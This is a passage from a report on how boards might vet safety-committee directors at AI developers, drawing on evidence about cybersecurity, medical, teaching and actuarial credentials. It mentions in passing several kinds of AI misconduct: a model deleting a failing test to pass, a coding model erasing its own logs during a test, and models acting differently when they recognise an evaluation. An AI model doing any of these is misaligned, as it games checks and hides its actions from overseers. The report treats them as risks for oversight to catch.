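Some of the best-known candidates may refuse to take part. Someone who has run a central bank may see little to gain from a test and a lot to lose if news of a failure gets out. A board can learn very little from a refusal, because able people with other offers and weak people who expect to fail both have reason to refuse.

Airlines have overcome similar feelings by making tests routine. Captains with decades of experience still take regular simulator checks, and their colleagues don't treat a check as an insult. A developer could ask every member of its safety committee, including the chair, to do the exercise each year. The certifier would publish only the names of those who pass, and would give everyone else private feedback and a second attempt with a different case. If a company tested only its newest or least famous director, the exercise would look like a punishment, and the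 other members would have no evidence that they could have passed it.

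## Do cybersecurity certifications predict good security leadership?

A board could also look for candidates who already hold a respected credential from a related field. Computer security is the closest, because its professional bodies built certifications while attackers kept changing their methods. Employers often use the best-known certifications as a proxy for knowledge and experience, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026). But there is almost no direct evidence that companies suffer fewer breaches when their security chiefs are certified.

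### What the certifications require

ISC2, a nonprofit membership body, awards the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which has more than 190,000 holders, according to ISC2's *One Constant. The CISSP Standard*. ISACA's Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) is for people who run security programmes. The UK Cyber Security Council, which the British government set up to oversee the profession, awards four titles, the highest of which is Chartered Cyber Security Professional.

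| | CISSP | CISM | Chartered title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Five years in at least two of eight subjects; a degree or another credential can replace one year | Five years of security management in at least three of four subjects | Practical knowledge of several specialisms and recognised expertise in one |
| Test | 100 to 150 questions in three hours | 150 questions | Other professionals assess evidence of past work |
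| Renewal | 120 credits over three years | 120 hours of education over three years, at least 20 a year | 75 hours of education and a new review every three years |

CISSP was the first security credential accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, according to ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary*. After the exam, another certified member must confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate's account of their experience is true. Candidates who don't know a member can ask ISC2 to do this instead, and ISC2 audits some applications at random (ISC2, *Apply for Certification*). For CISM, a supervisor or manager verifies the experience, according to ISACA's *How to get CISM certified*. Neither process includes an assessment of how well the candidate did the work, so a manager who ignored warnings for five years could qualify.

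Holders must also follow a code of ethics. At ISC2, a panel of peers can act against members who knowingly break the code, and those members may lose their certification. Members must report violations they see other members commit. A similar reporting duty could be useful on a safety committee, but it would need careful wording because directors often learn of misconduct from confidential papers.

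### How the syllabuses change

ISC2 repeats its job analysis every three years, and the results can be surprisingly stable. In April 2024, security and risk management rose from 15% to 16% of the CISSP exam and software security fell from 11% to 10%, while the other six subjects kept their shares, according to ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023). A new CISM outline is scheduled to take effect on 3 November 2026, according to ISACA's *How do I become CISM certified?*. In 2022, ISACA gave governance 17% of the CISM exam and incident management 30%, and its website now lists 18% and 29%.

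The foundations of security may change slowly. But the method also tends to produce stable results, because practitioners describe the job as it is now, and the same heading, such as "security operations", can cover very different questions from one exam to the next.

AI appears only twice in the CISSP outline, as a trend to cover in staff training and as a defensive tool, and not at all in the CISM outline. In separate guidance, ISC2 (2026) identifies AI concepts in more than 50 subject areas across its certifications, but it still decided that AI security needed its own credential. Axios reports that ISC2 is recruiting volunteers to define the subject and write questions, and hopes to begin trial exams in early 2027, more than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

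### Britain's chartered titles

The chartered title comes closer to assessing judgment. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard for Professional Competence & Commitment* (2023) treats the ability to recognise one's own limits and ask for help as part of competence. Candidates give evidence of their knowledge, communication, leadership, integrity and commitment to the profession. One suggested example is an occasion when they challenged unethical behaviour or poor practice, which is the kind of experience a safety director needs.

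The Council licenses other organisations to assess candidates, and their methods vary. CREST's *Professional Titles* advertises a route that replaces the formal interview with an application form and an employer's testimonial. This saves time, but interviews are one of the better predictors of job performance. If a certifier used this route for AI safety directors, the testimonial might come from a developer whose releases the candidate had approved.

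The titles have depended heavily on government support. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 new registrations, up from 231 the year before, and government funding that helped 306 people register. The trustees warned that the Council might struggle to continue in the longer term if its commercial income did not grow as forecast. Salivio's *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (2026) reports that the register had more than 1,000 people by April 2026.

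The government has also created demand for the Council's titles through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced approved exams with these titles for people who work in CHECK, a scheme for companies that test the security of government systems. Team leaders had to hold a title by 31 March 2025 and team members by 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. A certificate for AI safety directors may also need a major customer that requires it, since the American software engineering exam failed because too few people took it.

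### Cyber credentials for directors

Directors can obtain much less demanding credentials. In 2017, NACD began offering a course in cyber-risk oversight that leads to a certificate from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Digital Directors Network, an American membership body, certifies directors as "qualified technology experts".

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that public companies disclose any directors' cybersecurity expertise, which could include a certification. The commission dropped the proposal in 2023, after accepting that directors with broad skills in strategy and risk management often oversee security effectively without specialist knowledge. No published study appears to compare breaches at companies with and without directors who hold a cybersecurity certification.

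### The evidence on breaches

The evidence for security chiefs is almost as thin. Nobody appears to have shown that holding a CISSP, a CISM or a chartered title leads to fewer breaches, better audit findings or faster incident response. Most researchers have studied executives' experience instead, and their findings are hard to interpret.

*The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. A study of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 found a similar link, which was stronger at larger companies. But IT expertise isn't the same as a security certification, and a company that chooses a chief executive with an IT background might spend more on security no matter who led it.

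Another paper, *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*, looked at chief information officers (CIOs), who run a company's IT and often its security. According to a summary by Istari, a cyber-risk company, the paper found that breaches were more likely at companies that publicly disclosed having a CIO, but less likely if the CIO had past technology experience or had held the post for longer. Large companies with valuable data are more likely both to have a CIO and to attract attackers, so the first finding is not a reason to abolish the job.

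Companies may also hire certified security chiefs after a breach, which can make certification look harmful even if it has no effect. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 companies have a certified chief at the start of a year, and that 10% of companies suffer a breach that year whether or not their chief is certified. Half of the 80 breached companies without a certified chief then hire one. A researcher who checks at the end of the year will find that 25% of companies with certified chiefs had a breach (60 of 240), compared with about 5% of the others (40 of 760).

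In a 2016 study, Julia Higgs and colleagues found that companies with technology committees on their boards reported more breaches than other companies. The link came mainly from companies whose committees were recently formed. Some boards may have set up a committee because they were already worried about security. New committees may also have uncovered breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

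Late or missed detection causes problems for every study of this kind. *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security* (Sokol and Wang, 2023) cites an IBM figure of 287 days on average to identify and contain a breach, so a new security chief may report a breach that happened under the previous one. If two companies each suffer ten breaches, and one detects eight while the other detects three, the company with better monitoring will appear less secure.

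Researchers would also need large samples. Suppose certified security chiefs reduced the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 8%. A study would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would be quicker to hire one team of testers to attack a few hundred consenting companies, and to compare how far the testers got and how soon anyone noticed.

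After the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit agency, affected about 147 million people, critics questioned the credentials of the company's security chief, who had studied music. Congressional investigators found more direct causes. Staff had not fixed a known software flaw, an expired digital certificate had kept a monitoring device from inspecting traffic for 19 months, and lines of authority were unclear. A CISSP-certified security chief with the same powers might have done no better.

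Boards find it hard to judge security chiefs. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022) compares them to soothsayers because they interpret something mysterious and frightening for senior managers. It found that their insecure position led to self-serving behaviour, which it calls "cyber sophistry".

### Doctors, teachers and licences

Medicine has much stronger evidence, because each doctor treats many patients and hospitals record what happens to them. A 2024 study by Bradley Gray and colleagues covered about 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,000 hospital stays by older Americans. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. If 35 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die in that time, that is about three fewer deaths.

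Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training showed no such link, which is a reason for certifiers to be cautious about relying on references. The comparison is fairer than most because hospital patients usually get whichever doctor is on duty, but several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the exam.

Older research on certification was more mixed. In a 2002 review by Lisa Sharp and colleagues, 16 of 33 findings favoured certified doctors, three favoured uncertified ones and 14 showed no clear difference.

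The evidence for making doctors renew their certification is weaker. The American Board of Internal Medicine made certificates issued from 1990 expire after ten years, but let earlier holders keep theirs for life. In 2014, Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1989 with those certified in 1991. The renewal requirement made no measurable difference to avoidable hospital admissions, though the cost of care grew slightly more slowly among the doctors who had to renew. A certifier therefore shouldn't assume that requiring renewal would improve safety directors' decisions.

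The results for teachers are much less encouraging. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger (2008) used six years of data on pupils and recently hired teachers in New York City to compare teachers with ordinary certification, teachers from alternative programmes and uncertified teachers. On average, initial certification status made little difference to pupils' test scores, but teachers with the same status differed greatly from one another. Results from a teacher's first two years predicted later performance better than certification did. In an earlier study of Los Angeles, Robert Gordon, Kane and Staiger found that the gap between a good teacher and a middling one was about five times the gap between the average certified teacher and the average uncertified one.

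Licensing also has a mixed record. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing reviewed 12 studies of quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher quality in only two. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined 464 new US Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. But when American states began requiring midwives to be licensed in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by about 7%, according to D. Mark Anderson and colleagues.

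These findings differ partly because the credentials measure different things. Medical exams test diagnosis and treatment, which often have a known best answer that a doctor can use the same day. Teacher certification relied heavily on completed courses, while much of good teaching is keeping a class's attention and noticing which pupils don't understand.

The studies also make different comparisons. Many of New York's alternatively certified teachers had come through a competitive selection process, so they didn't represent unqualified people in general. Licensing researchers usually ask whether stricter rules improve a whole occupation, not whether people with a credential outperform those without one. If most dentists are already competent, stricter rules may mainly reduce their number. Midwifery had more room for improvement, and midwives could be taught simple, proven practices such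 as washing hands.

The medical results therefore support testing safety directors on settled questions, such as what a failed test shows, more than on release decisions, where nobody has established which choice is best.

### What a security background brings

Because there is so little evidence about the certificates, a board should look more closely at what security work teaches. Security professionals learn to ask what an opponent would try next. If managers report that a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, a security specialist would immediately ask what stops someone from trying again. An attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

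People who have handled a serious breach know that first reports are often wrong. They would ask staff to save the logs before restarting anything, and would doubt managers who announced after six hours that no data had left the company. ISACA's *What is covered on the CISM exam?* lists investigation, containment and post-incident reviews among its topics, but a multiple-choice exam can't show how someone behaves during a real incident, when they are tired and have only some of the facts.

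Security experience is most directly relevant to protecting model weights. A 2024 RAND report on that subject identified 38 ways to steal weights or gain unauthorised access to them, and described five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. A director with security experience would know to ask about bribed employees, suppliers and tampered hardware as well as passwords.

Some security methods can also help protect against the AI model itself. Companies already limit the harm a dishonest employee could do by giving each person only the access they need and requiring two people to approve important actions. Researchers in AI control use similar ideas to design safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them.

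### What it leaves out

The comparison with a dishonest employee has limits. A company may run thousands of copies of a model with the same fault, and may use another copy to monitor them. A model can also cause harm without an attacker or any malicious intent. For example, it might delete a failing software test because its training rewarded it for making all the tests pass. A security team would then have no intruder to lock out and possibly no faulty code to correct.

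Security testers are used to looking for a way in, and one success proves that a weakness exists. Model evaluators often have to support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A tester's persistence helps with this, but evaluators also need to know how to choose a representative set of tasks and how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Many harms to society involve no security breach. For example, a chatbot could deepen a user's delusions or help a government flood the internet with propaganda. A security chief might reasonably regard such problems as someone else's job, but a director on a safety committee may have to address them.

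Security managers also learn a standard for acceptable risk that doesn't suit catastrophes. One task in the ISACA outline is to reduce risk to "acceptable levels based on organizational risk appetite". That is sensible when a company is risking its own money or data and can restore its systems from a backup. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, most of the people at risk have no connection with the company, so the company's risk appetite is the wrong standard.

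For these reasons, a developer should want at least one person with serious security experience on its safety committee, as OpenAI has, but should not treat that experience as proof of wider competence. A board could use a short case to test how far a candidate's understanding extends. In one such case, a coding model deletes four hours of its own logs during a test, and the network records show no intruder. A candidate who thinks only about attackers may keep looking for one. A better candidate would cut off the model's access and preserve the remaining logs, as in any other incident, and then ask what behaviour the training had rewarded, whether other copies had done the same, and whether anyone would have noticed a deletion of only four minutes.

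## What can actuarial and financial risk qualifications teach about judging rare disasters?

A security background teaches directors about attackers but gives them little practice in judging disasters that have never happened. Actuaries may have more relevant experience. They estimate how much money insurers and pension funds need to keep promises that can last for decades. Much of this work concerns tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses on which there is little data. British actuaries must pass difficult exams and answer to a disciplinary system, and some jobs are reserved for them. The profession still failed badly at the insurer Equitable Life, for reasons mostly unrelated to its exams.

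### How actuaries qualify and stay qualified

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body, sets about a dozen exams in stages, from statistics to long written papers in a speciality such as pensions. Candidates also need several years of work experience to become Fellows, the senior grade. After problems with its exam technology, the IFoA moved candidates into supervised rooms and delivered more than 27,000 exams in two sessions, according to its *Qualify and learn*.

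Many candidates fail actuarial exams. In the first half of 2026, 124 of 179 Australian candidates (69%) passed the exam on managing assets and liabilities, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Actuary Program Results* (2026). In the later Fellowship stage, 11 of 25 (44%) passed banking, according to the Institute's *Fellowship Program Results* (2026). In the Institute's *Resilience and progress* (2026), the examiners advise candidates to practise writing at length because they can't use AI tools in the exam.

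A Fellow still needs a practising certificate for the most sensitive jobs, such as chief actuary of an insurer. This certificate comes close to a licence. Under IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026), first-time applicants must give an example of how they have shown each competency on a long list. The handbook's illustrations include challenging a board's decision effectively and standing behind one's advice. A panel of experienced actuaries assesses the application without seeing the applicant's name. However, applicants choose their own examples and an interview is optional, so the panel mostly judges how well they describe their judgment.

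The certificate lasts 12 months. Holders make a short declaration at most renewals and go through a full reassessment every third year. They normally complete 30 hours of education a year, at least half of it technical and relevant to the reserved role. The IFoA can revoke a certificate if it has serious concerns about the quality of the holder's work.

The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) technical standards require actuaries to record their important assumptions and judgments and explain how uncertain the results are. The IFoA requires its members to consider whether another person should review their work, and to speak up about conduct they believe is unethical or unlawful. Its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel members.

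### A risk exam without a reserved job

The best-known credential for risk managers in banks and investment firms is the Financial Risk Manager (FRM), from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP). GARP's *FRM Program and Exams* gives an average study time of about 240 hours, roughly eleven times the length of the NACD certificate course for directors. In November 2025, 47% of candidates passed Part I and 50% passed Part II. Between 2010 and 2023, pass rates for both parts stayed between 39% and 63%, according to GARP's *FRM Historical Pass Rates* (2024).

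| | IFoA practising certificate | FRM |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Fellowship exams, then a module for the role | 100 and 80 multiple-choice questions, four hours each |
| Experience | Fellowship experience and an example for each competency | Two years of relevant full-time work |
| Further education | Normally 30 hours a year | Voluntary |
| Renewal | Every year, with full reassessment every third year | None stated |
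| Effect of losing it | The holder must leave the reserved job | The holder may go on working in risk management |

GARP's *FRM FAQs* define the experience requirement broadly, accepting jobs in trading, audit and consulting if risk is a meaningful part of the work. GARP has a code of conduct and can withdraw the title, but no law reserves a job for FRM holders. The credential therefore shows that someone once knew a lot about financial risk, but not that anyone has checked their work since.

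### What fifty years of losses can show

European and British rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss so large that it should happen only once in 200 years. In other words, an insurer should have a 99.5% chance of getting through the next year. Few insurers have anything like 200 years of relevant data. The chance that a 50-year record contains no loss of that size is

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

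Most insurers with 50 years of records will never have seen the loss they must prepare for. The other 22% will have seen it at least once, and from their records it will appear to happen at least once every 50 years.

A clean record is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely, as with forty failed attempts to misuse a model. A loss with a 5.8% chance of occurring each year, or about 1 in 17, would still have a 5% chance of not occurring in 50 years (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). An insurer would need almost 600 years without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 200.

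Actuaries get more from short records by using extreme-value methods, which concentrate on the largest losses. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high threshold follow a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Suppose that losses pass a threshold u about once in ten years. A 1-in-200-year loss is 20 times rarer, and its size is

u + (σ/ξ) × (20^ξ − 1)

Here σ sets the scale of the losses above the threshold, and ξ sets how slowly very large losses become rarer. If the threshold u is £100 million, σ is £50 million and ξ is 0.5, the 1-in-200-year loss is about £447 million. If ξ is close to zero instead, that loss is about £250 million. But 50 years of data would contain only about five losses above the threshold, so the standard error of ξ would be at least 0.45. The insurer could not tell which figure was right, although they are nearly £200 million apart.

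Insurers therefore add other evidence by pooling their records and simulating thousands of storms using physics and data on buildings. They also run stress tests to estimate what would happen to the company if, for example, share prices halved. Experts fill the remaining gaps with judgment. If they write down each assumption and the reason for it, a reviewer can later find the one that failed.

The 1-in-200 standard itself would be far too weak for AI catastrophes. If six developers each barely met it and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would still be about one in four. Insurers can accept the standard because other firms and compensation schemes can pay most of a failed insurer's customers. No amount of capital would compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed most people.

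### How Equitable Life went wrong

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Equitable Life sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a yearly income. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees* reproduces an example the company gave its directors. A customer had £100,000, including a £20,000 final bonus that was not guaranteed. The guaranteed rate was 10%, and the market rate had fallen to 7.5%. The customer might have expected £10,000 a year, but Equitable applied the 10% only to the other £80,000 and paid £8,000.

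The guarantees first became valuable in late 1993, when interest rates fell. That November Andrew Soundy, an actuary at Equitable, warned the chief executive, Roy Ranson, that people might think this approach underhand. Soundy made no progress when he met Ranson and another senior actuary, Chris Headdon. In September 1998, executives put the worst-case cost of changing the approach at £1.5 billion. They decided to continue, and Headdon made clear that actuarial staff should support the approach without question. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled it unlawful. Equitable closed to new business that December and cut the value of its policies the following July.

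Lord Penrose, the Scottish judge who led the government's inquiry, said that £1.5 billion of claims should not, on the face of it, have brought down a company with £32 billion (quoted in Hansard, 2004). Equitable was already weak because for years it had declared larger bonuses than its assets could support.

Ranson was also Equitable's appointed actuary, responsible for valuing what the company owed its customers and telling the board its true position. He held both jobs from 1991 to 1997. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman called the regulators' supervision "passive, reactive, and complacent", partly because they let him hold both.

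Penrose found that the board's collective skills were inadequate and that its non-executives depended so heavily on Ranson that they could hardly influence how he managed the company's finances. Directors who understood the guarantees might have asked what would happen if a court disagreed with the company's lawyers. The Independent also reports that the small group running Equitable did not welcome interference.

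But the senior actuaries had heard the warning seven years before the court's ruling, so harder actuarial exams would probably not have saved the company. More seriously, its actuarial work lacked independence and was not challenged enough. Ranson valued the liabilities as actuary while running the business as chief executive, and the audit did not cover his calculations. A professional rule also prevented actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries. A frontier AI developer whose chief executive is the only AI researcher on its board, as at Anthropic, has part of this weakness, however honest that person is.

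### What the profession changed

The government then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) describes an "understanding gap" between actuaries and their clients, many of whom simply trusted the advice. Clients wanted certainty about the future, and actuaries often appeared to provide it. Professional standards had been weak, ambiguous or too narrow, and nobody actively monitored whether actuaries followed them.

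Morris rejected continued self-regulation but thought a dedicated state regulator would cost too much for a profession of 4,500 qualified members, so he recommended that the FRC oversee it. That oversight began in April 2006, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006), which also mentions a new board to set technical standards. Regulators had already abolished the appointed actuary's role in December 2004 and required life insurers' auditors to take advice from a separate actuary. Morris also wanted the insurance industry to consider training non-executive directors to question actuarial advice.

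These reforms put more people in a position to disagree with an actuary but did much less to improve actuaries' forecasting, though improvement may not have been possible.

### Risk managers before the 2008 crisis

Banks employed many trained risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis, and the FRM had existed for about a decade. Some of their failures came from a lack of knowledge. Many models relied on data from a period in which American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, and underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. It was sensible to conclude that the moves did not follow a bell curve, because under one, even a single such day would have been unlikely in the whole history of the universe.

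Other failures would have happened even with perfect models. Managers at Lehman Brothers raised the bank's risk limits when its investments exceeded them and left some of its riskiest investments out of stress tests, according to a court-appointed examiner. Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS, which needed a rescue in 2008, denied that this was the reason. Many bankers also received bonuses for a year's profits long before losses on the same deals appeared.

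GARP revises the FRM syllabus every year, but regulators made the more important changes. They began to run regular stress tests of large banks. International rules moved away from value at risk, a threshold that losses should rarely exceed, towards expected shortfall, the average of the losses that exceed it. Britain made named senior managers personally accountable for their areas. American law now requires the largest banks to have a board risk committee that includes at least one member with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm.

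### What a safety committee could borrow

Writing down assumptions would be the easiest practice to copy. A developer's risk report could list every important assumption with its author, its evidence, and a result that would overturn it. One entry might record the head of security's estimate, based on a single outside test, that thieves would need two months to remove a stolen model's safeguards. When the next model arrived, the committee could ask whether anyone had repeated the test.

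A duty to speak up would also carry over to AI safety, but staff need someone to report to besides the person they are worried about. Soundy took his concern to Ranson, who was responsible for the policy. A developer could let any evaluator add a dissenting page to the committee's papers without a manager's approval. The committee would have to protect that evaluator's career, or few people would use this right.

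Peer review is useful if the reviewer is independent. When British actuaries introduced it for pension advice in 2004, the reviewer could be a close colleague. HM Treasury's review called for independent experts instead. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to that standard, though Anthropic could have blocked publication of at least one.

The penalty for losing certification is harder to copy. Actuaries who lose a practising certificate must give up the job that requires it, but a director who lost a voluntary AI safety certification could stay on the board. A developer could close part of this gap by promising to replace any committee member whose certification is withdrawn.

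Disciplinary panels should also punish concealment and carelessness rather than unpopular forecasts. Morris pointed out that an actuary who, at the start of the 1990s, correctly predicted the low inflation and interest rates of the later part of the decade would have lost a lot of credibility. In a field as divided as AI safety, a panel could easily punish someone for a forecast that later proves correct.

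Penrose thought that actuaries' guidance had tended towards the lowest common denominator because it depended on consensus. The same could happen to the standards that the six companies in the White House accord write together, since any of them could hold out for weaker ones.

### What they cannot borrow

An insurer's simplest model of catastrophe multiplies an event's frequency by its average cost. A flood that happens once in 50 years and costs the insurer £5 billion has an expected cost of £100 million a year. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate either number, and researchers have not agreed on a model to use instead.

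*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot yet even list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. Its proposal builds on an exercise in American terrorism insurance. The government described an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers had to estimate their losses.

For AI, one team would write similarly detailed catastrophe scenarios, including what might have prevented each catastrophe. Underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate the probability and damage of each. They would work separately from the first team, because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it likely. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they thought of new dangers.

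A safety committee could use such scenarios to find events that a risk report had left out, but the probabilities would deserve much less trust. Underwriters who price hurricanes eventually learn how wrong their estimates were. With AI catastrophes, they would have too few outcomes to check their estimates against, the same problem that makes forecasts of rare events so hard to score.

AI safety directors also lack a statutory role. An insurer must have a chief actuary, so qualified people have some power to refuse to sign. No law requires a qualified person to approve a frontier model, and a developer that dislikes one adviser's opinion can ask another.

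### What actuaries have said about AI catastrophe

Actuaries have begun to worry about AI. Li (2026) reports in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* that 350 risk managers in insurance and finance, surveyed in January 2026, ranked harmful outcomes from AI first among 17 emerging risks. Some may have been thinking of faulty decisions about insurance claims rather than catastrophe.

The most direct treatment of extinction is *AI* (Byrne and Davis, 2024), a talk that two actuaries gave to IFoA members in May 2024. The speakers drew a tree that splits the future by whether humanity survives, whether the outcome comes about actively or passively, and whether AI or people lead it. They gave the branches probabilities, which they labelled as illustrations, and drew similar trees for climate change and a meteor strike. A committee could use such a tree to find the branch on which its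 members disagree. But the speakers took their list of possible routes to extinction from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and advised actuaries to focus for now on nearer risks such as discrimination and malicious use.

Other work is about smaller losses or the actuarial profession's future. In *Insurance for AI?*, Drabik interviews the founder of a company that helps insure AI systems, and opens with a one-person startup that collapses after a chain of AI errors. Actuarial Review's *Four Futures for Actuaries in the Coming Age of AGI* (2026) considers what might become of actuaries. *Brothers Grimm knew actuaries are needed* (2025), a personal blog post on the website of the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), urges actuaries to be among the first to blow the whistle if AI escapes human control.

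No actuarial body appears to have published a standard or a model for catastrophic AI risk. The IFoA has gone further on climate change, joining the University of Exeter in urging policymakers to plan for the "risk of ruin", the risk of passing the point beyond which society can no longer adapt (IFoA's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate 'ruin'* (2024)). Its new AI practice board, formed in November 2025 (IFoA's *AI Manifesto*), could attempt something similar, although AI researchers have much weaker models to offer it than climate scientists do.

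### Risk-management training as a criterion for directors

A developer should want at least one person on its safety committee who has worked seriously on rare, severe losses. The American rule for large banks is a reasonable model because it requires experience rather than a certificate, since an FRM holder may only have passed two exams on financial risk. The most useful experience would include signing an opinion about a rare, severe loss and defending it against an independent reviewer. A former chief actuary has probably done this, and a nuclear safety inspector with no financial credential may have too.

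The IFoA states that even a practising certificate, the stronger credential, does not mean that the holder is competent for a particular post, and it leaves insurers' directors to make their own enquiries. An AI developer would need to enquire further, because the certificate does not cover AI.

Risk training can also make people too comfortable with numbers. A board could check for this by showing candidates an estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Weaker candidates might compare the figure with the company's risk limit and approve the release. Better ones would ask which events it covers, who supplied the judgments behind it, and whether those people had a stake in the release. They would also ask whether the company would still release the model if the true chance were 1 in 100.
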